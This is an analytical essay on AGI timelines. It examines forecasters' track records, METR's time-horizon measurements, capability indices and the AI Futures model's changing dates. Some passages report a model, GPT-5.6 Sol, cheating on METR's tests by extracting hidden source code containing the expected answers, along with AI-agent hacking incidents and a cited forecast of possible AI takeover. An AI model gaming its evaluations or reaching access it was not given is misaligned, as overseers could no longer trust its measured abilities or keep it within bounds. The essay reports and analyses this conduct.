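Hassabis may also have changed his definition of AGI. At Davos in January 2026, he said it would need all the cognitive abilities that people have, including those that produced general relativity and Mozart's music (quoted in Marcus 2026, *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*). It would also need physical intelligence, which he thought robots were still far from having. In August, he described AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities (Kanchwala 2026, *'It's Soon'*). If that description leaves out physical intelligence, dropping this hard requirement could explain part of his move from the early 2030s to 2028. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, accepts the January definition and expects no such system this decade.

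TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026) collects the forecasts by Musk, Suleyman, Amodei and Karpathy in the table below. It is second-hand and not careful, since it gives 2040, the answer to one version of AI Impacts' 2023 question, as the survey's overall date. The two November forecasts appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post on how people revised their timelines after METR, an organisation that measures what AI can do, reported from inside Anthropic. Altman's forecast is from a TechCrunch headline.

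| Person | Date | Forecast | Interest in the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | January 2026 | AGI by the end of 2026 | Runs xAI, which develops AI models |
| Paul Christiano | November 2026 | Very rapid progress very soon, and a possible takeover by AI within 6 to 12 months | AI safety researcher who wants developers to pause |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | November 2026 | Somewhat under a 50% chance that AI able to automate AI research fully will arrive in 2027 | Writes a newsletter on AI and argues that people need more time |
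| Mustafa Suleyman | February 2026 | Human-level performance on most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months | Heads Microsoft AI |
| Dario Amodei | January 2026 | AGI within a few years, possibly by 2027 | Heads Anthropic |
| Sam Altman | October 2025 | A "legitimate AI researcher" at OpenAI by 2028 | Heads OpenAI |
| Demis Hassabis | August 2026 | AGI in 2028 or 2029 | Heads Google DeepMind |
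| Gary Marcus | mid-2026 | No AGI this decade | Has a public reputation as a critic of current AI |
| Andrej Karpathy | early 2026 | AGI about ten years away | Former OpenAI researcher who founded an AI education company |

The five company heads benefit when people believe AGI is close, because it helps them raise money and hire. Christiano and Mowshowitz have no AI model to sell, but a near date helps the case for slowing down. They may equally want a slowdown because they expect AGI soon. Marcus would be embarrassed if AGI arrived by 2028. These interests are a reason to check each person's record, but they don't show that a forecast is wrong.

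One warning sign is a predicted date that keeps getting pushed back. Musk predicted AGI by 2025, then moved the date to 2026. A reader commenting on Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* complained that Amodei had predicted something very like AGI in two to three years, and twenty months later was still saying two to three years.

That is less damning than it sounds. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance of happening within 30 months, with the same chance each month. The probability that 20 months pass without it is 0.5^(20/30), or about 63%, and the forecaster could then honestly repeat the original forecast. But the probability of three such waits in a row is only 25%, so this defense is less convincing after repeated delays.

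### Predictions from before 2015

The best-known failed forecasts are much older. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous website, lists several by founders of the field. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Marvin Minsky said in 1970 that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away, and in 1988 Hans Moravec gave a date of around 2010.

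A list of only failed forecasts can't show how common such failures were. In a 1972 poll of 67 AI and computer science experts, summarised by AI Impacts, only about a third made Simon's mistake of expecting human-level intelligence in 20 years. Another third expected it in 50 years, and the remaining third later than that.

In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing to* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined a collection of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a usable date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction, the most common range for both experts and non-experts. That range is convenient for predictors because the date is close enough to interest an audience, but they may have retired by the time it arrives.

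AI Impacts thinks people who predict human-level AI probably don't tend to place it just within their own lifetimes, as some suspect people do with exciting technologies. It takes selection bias more seriously. People who expect quick progress are more likely to go into AI research, and even more likely to work on AGI, so experts as a group probably expect human-level AI too soon. AI Impacts thinks this bias could shift their forecasts by decades.

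Most of the forecasts in the table above don't fit Armstrong and Sotala's pattern, because their predicted dates are within five years. The people who made them will mostly still be in their jobs when the date comes, which gives them a reason to be careful that people making 20-year forecasts lack. Minsky's short-range forecast was still wrong.

### Forecasts since 2019

In recent years forecasters have more often erred by underestimating progress, at least on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by superforecasters, AI experts, the public, company heads and himself. FrontierMath, in the table below, is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of competitive programming problems.

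| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
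| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company heads slightly overestimated it. If company heads said something would happen in six months, it tended to happen in six to eighteen.

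The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one, though mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof. In November Zvi's *AI #196* reported that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

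Todd had some interest in the verdict, because he was scoring a contest he had taken part in and had already published an essay arguing for a significant chance of AGI by 2030. He does report his own misses, saying that two of his five formal forecasts were much too slow. The other three were within his stated range, though he thinks one of them, $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. The Forecasting Research Institute reached a similar view of its LEAP panel. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026), it said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

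Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old rate and the new one. Second, he misread low scores. A model that goes from 2% to 4% has doubled its score, and doubling again from 10% would take it to 20%, not 12%.

Forecasters made the same kind of mistake before the current boom. In 2019 Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Open Philanthropy, 2023) reports that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but not on other measures, such as computing power and publication counts. The bias therefore seems specific to benchmarks, and people who correct for it should be cautious about applying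 the correction to anything else.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, erred in the opposite direction by predicting overall progress that was too fast. In the scenario, AI automates coding and then becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared how fast each measure had moved with their scenario and found that overall progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026, and Todd gives 70% to 90%. At 65%, the transition from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. The scenario underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

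Some well-known forecasts were simply too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed:

- Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected AI to make radiologists obsolete by 2021.
- Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of code by the end of 2025.
- Musk expected AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025.
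- Altman expected AI agents to join the workforce in 2025.

The one prediction that came true was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The website selects the most attention-grabbing predictions, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. The annual State of AI Report grades all its own year-ahead predictions. Of the 69 made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong.

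The difference between the correct forecast and the wrong ones is more useful than the number of each. The Olympiad forecast was about a test score, while the wrong forecasts, on radiologists and agents, were about jobs. Before using AI for a job, an employer has to trust the system, fit it into the work and find that it can do the parts no test covers. For example, radiologists also talk to surgeons, which a model doesn't do even if it reads scans better than they do.

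### How far the benchmark record carries over

LEAP's median forecast for AGI is 2050, but the same panel has underestimated near-term progress, so it seems fair to move that date earlier. How much earlier depends mostly on the gap between scoring well on a test and doing the work.

Todd had expected a bigger gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new results, but models crossed it within months. He and most other forecasters were right, however, to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The political writer Richard Hanania makes a similar distinction in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*. He grants that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, but asks where the growth and the job losses are.

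The recent misses also amount to fewer separate errors than it seems. Mathematics scores, coding scores and the time horizon all rose faster than expected largely because the 2024 trend continued. Someone who had predicted only that the trend would continue would have done well on most of Todd's table. That would be close to a single correct prediction, and it leaves open whether the trend will last another fifteen years.

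Errors also grow with the length of the forecast. At 65% of the expected pace, something due in two years takes about three, and something due in twenty takes about 31. Superforecasters have shown their skill over much shorter periods. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters judged events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days ahead.

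Forecasting skill also doesn't always carry over to a new kind of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now match the best people on ordinary questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such systems about a year earlier on conditional questions (if one thing happens, how likely is another?), they did significantly worse.

The record is least informative about the physical world, because nothing in Todd's table involves a machine that has to move an object. Forecasts of such machines have often been too early. Between 2017 and 2022, companies developing self-driving cars announced very aggressive schedules, and one of the leaders, Cruise, later shut down its robotaxi business. Several companies that tried to automate factory work with AI also failed. A forecaster who expects human-level AI sooner because of FrontierMath therefore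 has no reason yet to expect robots sooner too.

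## Measured trends in what AI can do on its own

A score on a test like FrontierMath stops being useful once models get close to 100%, and it gives little idea of how much of a person's work a model could take over. The non-profit METR tries to avoid both problems with the time horizon, which measures a model's ability in hours of skilled human work. People who think human-level AI is close often point to how fast the time horizon has grown.

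### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first needs tasks of very different lengths. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with two existing collections of tasks and 66 new short ones. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a computer can score the answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives two examples. Training a classifier, a program that sorts things into categories, takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.

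METR then pays people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these people are professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average, and they generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. If it has no reliable timings for a task, it may use an expert's estimate.

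Next, the model attempts the same tasks. METR puts it inside a scaffold, a program that passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results, so the model can work through many steps by itself. In the original measurements, each model tried each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR now runs each model on each task six times, and its staff check suspicious runs for cheating.

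Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures. The curve gives the chance *P* that the model completes a task that takes a person time *t*, and one way to write it is

*P*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*).

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which *P* is one half, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of task length, so going from 5 minutes to 10 minutes is the same step as going from 5 hours to 10 hours. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is *h* / 4^(1/*k*).

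The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that, on METR's first set of tasks, the model had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes. Those two figures imply a shallow curve, with *k* about 0.58. On that curve, the model has a 40% chance of completing a ten-hour task, which is about twice as long as its 50% horizon. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result. Because the curve is shallow, a system with a long 50% horizon can still be unreliable on much shorter tasks.

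GPT-5's horizon on the first set of tasks was a little over two hours, but it didn't have an even chance of success on every task near that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In a note on the method's limitations (METR, 2026), one of its main authors explains that the horizon measures the human labour in a task, though people often take it for the time an AI can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. Solving a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still counts as a one-hour task, because a thousand people could share the problems out. A real ten-hour task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a fault that makes sense only to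 someone who remembers the earlier ones.

### From minutes to hours

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, a larger set of 228 tasks, and measured 14 models again. The first five rows below come from that release. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and the interval for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

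| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
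| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following a few data points too closely. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of older models less, according to METR's post on its modelling assumptions (2026). Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours could therefore fall to about 4.3. The last two rows date from after the correction.

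A 20% error is small compared with the width of the confidence intervals. METR calculates these by randomly resampling its tasks and runs many times and refitting the curve each time. The upper bound for Claude Opus 4.6 is 13 times the lower bound. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," David Rein of METR wrote, as Lee reports. To locate a horizon precisely, METR needs many tasks that the model fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest in the set. The intervals for GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.6 are still far apart, so the horizon grew a great deal in three years, although how much and how fast are uncertain.

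### How fast the horizon doubles

METR's January release gives three doubling times, which differ mostly because they start from different years. The time horizon doubled every 196 days measured from 2019, every 131 days from 2023, and every 89 days from 2024. Press reports, including Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), often use a rounder figure of four months. METR had suggested in 2025 that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. According to its January note on limitations, horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, which is a doubling about every three and a half months.

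The choice of tasks also affects how fast progress appears. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the first set and 131 on the new one. Both calculations use mostly the same models, so better AI does not explain the change. On the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. The March correction lowered the estimates for recent models most, which should have flattened the line a little, so a doubling time of 89 days may be somewhat too short.

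Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth since then came from crossing this easy range, but the growth since early 2025, when horizons passed an hour, did not.

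### An extrapolation to month-long tasks

People often use the trend to estimate when the horizon will reach a month of human work, or about 167 working hours. Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, so reaching a month would require growth by a factor of 167/12, or about 13.9, which is about 3.8 doublings.

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 167 hours | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
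| 89 days | January 2027 | The pace since 2024 continues |
| 4 months | May 2027 | Growth slows somewhat from that pace |
| 131 days | June 2027 | The average pace since 2023 continues |
| 196 days | February 2028 | The recent speed-up was temporary and growth returns to its average since 2019 |

Every date in the table also depends on the starting point of 12 hours. At four months per doubling, starting from the bottom of Claude Opus 4.6's interval (5 hours) moves the date from May 2027 to October 2027. Starting from the top (66 hours) moves it to July 2026, which has already passed. The starting point can shift the date by about as much as the choice between doubling times of 89 and 196 days.

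Growth also has to stay exponential. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line, and it has seen no evidence of a slowdown. But growth that eventually levels off looks exponential early on, so a good fit so far can't rule out a later slowdown.

The table can be roughly checked against an estimate for November 2026, nine and a half months after the starting point. By then the 50% horizon should have reached about 113 hours if it doubles every 89 days, 62 hours if it doubles every four months and 33 hours if it doubles every 196 days. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that Benjamin Todd estimated 30 to 40 hours for the best available models. If Todd meant the 50% horizon, which seems likely, his estimate fits the slowest of the three trends. It would also fit faster growth from a starting point below 12 hours.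 He extrapolated the estimate from another index, so it doesn't settle which trend is right.

A 50% success rate is also a low standard for a month of work. Naam puts Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at four hours in early 2026. Reaching 167 hours would take 5.4 more doublings, or until about the beginning of 2028 at four months each. Requiring 80% success therefore delays the May 2027 date by about eight months.

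Most of METR's tasks come from three technical fields, so none of these dates is an estimate of when human-level AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project and others use the same trend in more elaborate forecasting models.

### Why the newest models are the hardest to measure

METR has run short of difficult tasks. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Only five of the 228 would take 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR (2026) called the new set nearly saturated in its February 2026 progress report, about a month after releasing it.

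Cheating makes the problem worse. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method that the task forbids. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs with cheating, and METR considered neither figure reliable. The scoring decision alone changes the estimate by about 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months.

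METR (2026) used five tasks in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether the model would greatly speed up AI research. One was a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America, citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at work that needs judgement than at coding. For example, when METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

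### Tidy tasks and messy work

These results support an older criticism that METR's main tasks are too tidy to represent real jobs. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the time horizon shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He relies partly on differences that Kwa and colleagues had listed themselves. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The AI doesn't have to work with or compete against anyone. Few tasks require it to use a scarce resource carefully or penalize it for mistakes. A person repairing a company's payment system faces all four difficulties.

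METR accepts much of this. It found that AI agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of checking it automatically. It also compares the people it times to new hires, because they don't know the project when they start. Someone who has worked on the same code for years might finish a two-hour task much faster. An AI with an eight-hour horizon therefore can't do everything an experienced employee does in a working day.

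OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has since estimated how often the company's coding agents succeed at tasks from its own researchers' work. On tasks of two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. By comparison, a model with a 12-hour horizon and a curve as shallow as Claude Opus 4.5's should complete about 70% of three-hour tasks. Success also depended on the kind of work, with agents completing 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

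Naam used OpenAI's figures to calculate an 80% horizon of 16 minutes, after allowing for vague instructions and faulty tools. Similar data from Google gave him about nine minutes. Estimates based on METR's trend are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one. Part of the gap arises because METR times newcomers, while Naam says experts in the relevant field might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would leave a roughly threefold gap for the OpenAI figure.

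A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real work were doubling every four months, it would reach METR's current figure in about 20 months, so messiness would delay the dates in the table but not make them meaningless. Naam's claim that the horizon on real work is growing more slowly is therefore more important. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much less between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

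OpenAI's success rates on longer tasks support the trend more. In March, agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks. In October, they completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, which suggests that the horizon at those lower success rates more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's trend since 2019. Both findings could be right if agents improved at long tasks but kept failing at some short ones. In that case, AI would become useful for big projects well before anyone could leave it unsupervised. Seven months of data from one company is too little to tell whether that pattern will last.

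METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a version of the method to activities beyond software, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. The horizons showed similar exponential growth, but their lengths were very different. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. A single horizon for "AI" would hide that range, since a system could have a month-long horizon in programming and a horizon of a few minutes in some other paid work.

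### Measures that don't use task length

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one score. GPT-4 scored about 126, GPT-5 scored 150, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 167. Since September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months. This agrees with METR's recent trend but doesn't independently confirm it, because the rule comes from models that METR had measured.

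The index also has some of the same gaps. Epoch AI found signs that progress had sped up in three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose results a computer can't easily check.

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index. METR investigated the company's research for 11 weeks and found that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. As of October 2026, METR attributes most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The cause matters for extrapolation because a company can't keep increasing its spending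 at a growing rate forever, while help from AI might grow as the models improve.

ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system works out the rules of an unfamiliar interactive puzzle. People can solve all of its puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the best leading model scored about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software around the model, and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's methods for managing the model's memory of the session. Either score is a large rise in six months, which makes it less plausible that recent progress is confined to tasks like the ones in the training data, though the puzzles still have definite solutions that a computer can check.

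### Autonomy without authority or physical power

The time horizon measures only one of the three senses of agency, autonomy. METR gives the model a goal and some tools, then lets it work without direction. This shows almost nothing about authority, because METR supplies all the access the model needs inside a test computer. The software tasks don't involve physical power either. The nearest thing to it in METR's wider comparison is self-driving, which covers only the control of a vehicle that people have already built.

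The trend therefore doesn't refute the buildup argument, but it gives reason to doubt premise 2, which holds that people would have to grant power deliberately. Users have little reason to give passwords to an assistant they must check every five minutes, but they have more reason to let one that can work through a day-long job open files, run programs and buy computing time without asking. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating challenges the premise more directly, because the model found a way to read hidden source code that METR had not meant to give it. The Indian Express also mentions several hacking incidents involving AI agents in 2026 that happened outside METR's tests.

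## Models that turn the trends into dates

To get a date for human-level AI from METR's trend, forecasters also have to decide how long a time horizon would be enough and whether growth will speed up or slow down. They build models to work out what follows from these choices. Forecasters building the early models had no benchmark trend to extrapolate, so they started from the human brain.

### Biological anchors

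Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI for around 2010 by comparing the speed of computers with an estimate of how many operations the brain performs each second. In 1999 he moved his date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg made similar comparisons around 2000 and arrived at the late 2020s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra asked a different question in a report that forecasters call "biological anchors". She wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a system as capable as the brain, which is far more than it takes to run one. She worked in four steps:

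1. She took the brain to perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second.
2. She turned that into several possible training costs. A brain that learns for 30 years performs about 10²⁴ operations, which gives a low estimate. Repeating the whole of evolution would take about 10⁴¹. Her other estimates, mostly for artificial neural networks of roughly brain-like size, fell between these.
3. She forecast how much computation a developer could afford each year as chips got cheaper and budgets grew. Better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation, so she counted them as extra computation. Forecasters call the combined total effective compute.
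4. She gave each training cost a weight and worked out the chance that a developer could afford enough by each year.

Her median forecast for "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution, was 2050. In 2022 she moved it to 2040.

The lowest and highest estimates of the computing power needed for training differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Even if effective compute grew tenfold every year, closing that gap would take 17 years, so the date depends heavily on the weights. It also depends on the forecast of what developers can afford. The researcher Tom Davidson kept Cotra's approach but added the effect of AI speeding up its own development, and his model first gave 2040. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. The AI Futures Project reports that, with the newer data, his model gives a date in the late 2020s or early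 2030s.

### The AI Futures model

The AI Futures Project uses METR's time horizon instead of the brain. Its first milestone is the automated coder, which an AI company would value more than all its human software engineers. In the simplest version of the calculation, the wait is

*T* = *d* × log₂(*R* / *h*),

where *h* is the current time horizon at 80% success, *R* is the horizon an automated coder would need, and *d* is the doubling time. If *h* was four hours in March 2026 and a working year is 2,000 hours, the formula gives these dates:

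| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of work | January 2031 | September 2029 |
| 1 year of work | April 2030 | March 2029 |

Nobody knows the right value of *R*. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, has asked whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would need to be 100 years. Those two values are about ten doublings apart, or about three and a half years if each doubling takes four months.

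The full model adds three complications. Growth in computing power and research staff may slow, which would delay the date. AI may speed up AI research, which would bring the date forward. The time horizon may also grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the one before. The forecasters find this plausible because an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, and an exponential curve never reaches infinity. In December 2025, replacing this assumption with a plain exponential delayed Kokotajlo's date for the automated coder by five years, to 2034. A plain exponential with a four-month doubling time gave 2030.

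Besides writing code, AI researchers need what the forecasters call research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results. The model's second main milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, is an AI with enough research taste to make all human researchers obsolete. The milestone closest to human-level AI is "top-expert-dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental work. The forecasters warn that their modeling of the step from research ability to general ability is very rough.

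The last milestone in the model is superintelligence, defined as AI that exceeds the best people at virtually all mental tasks by twice as much as those people exceed the median professional. In December 2025 Eli Lifland, one of the model's authors, gave a 30% chance that superintelligence would follow the automated coder within one year and a 60% chance that it would do so within three.

### How the medians moved

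| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | about 2027 when he began writing | 2030 | – |
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 | New model, in which AI speeds up research less |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | Shorter doubling time; for Kokotajlo, also a lower required horizon |
| August 2026 | slightly earlier | slightly earlier | New anchors: coding uplift and revenue |
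| November 2026 | 2027, for a harder milestone | 2027, for a harder milestone | METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic |

The middle three rows are for the automated coder. In the AXRP podcast episode *50* (2026), Lifland said that the timing of the *AI 2027* scenario was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own date of 2030 was for a "superhuman coder", a slightly stronger milestone.

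The move in December 2025 came mostly from corrections to the model. With Lifland's middle values for every input, the old model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one in December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller estimate of how much AI would help with research before it could automate coding. The old model did not account for software improvements getting harder to find, and a bug made its estimate too high. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, and another from slower growth in computing power and staff. The last year came from changes to other inputs, mostly those that control how the horizon grows.

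New evidence played a larger part in April. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's new set of tasks and added results from newer models. Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the required horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. In the simple formula, his two changes bring the date forward by 22 months, but his actual median moved by about a year and a half.

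By August the group wanted to rely less on a horizon requirement that nobody could determine precisely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to estimate when coding will be automated. The group prefers the one that uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus one. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift minus one would then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

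Estimates of today's uplift vary widely. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thinks is too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Answers from Anthropic's staff averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.04 gives a date of spring 2030, and one of 4 gives September 2027.

AI company revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the revenue method, the forecasters extend that relationship to their guess of how much a company with an automated coder would earn. Revenue is a loose guide to ability because it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company keeps for its own research.

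Kokotajlo took some confidence from all three methods giving him nearly the same date. But the methods are not very independent, because he chose the inputs for each, and the group admits it may have favoured values that fitted its existing views. Lifland and colleagues also clarified in August that their dates assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or a voluntary pause could delay the milestones without proving the model wrong.

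The November change was the most abrupt. In August Kokotajlo, who usually gives the earliest dates in the group, had estimated a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all said that one would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They were reacting to METR's estimate, from its investigation of Anthropic, that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's acceleration. They calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that comes five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors.

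### Whether AI research by AI compounds

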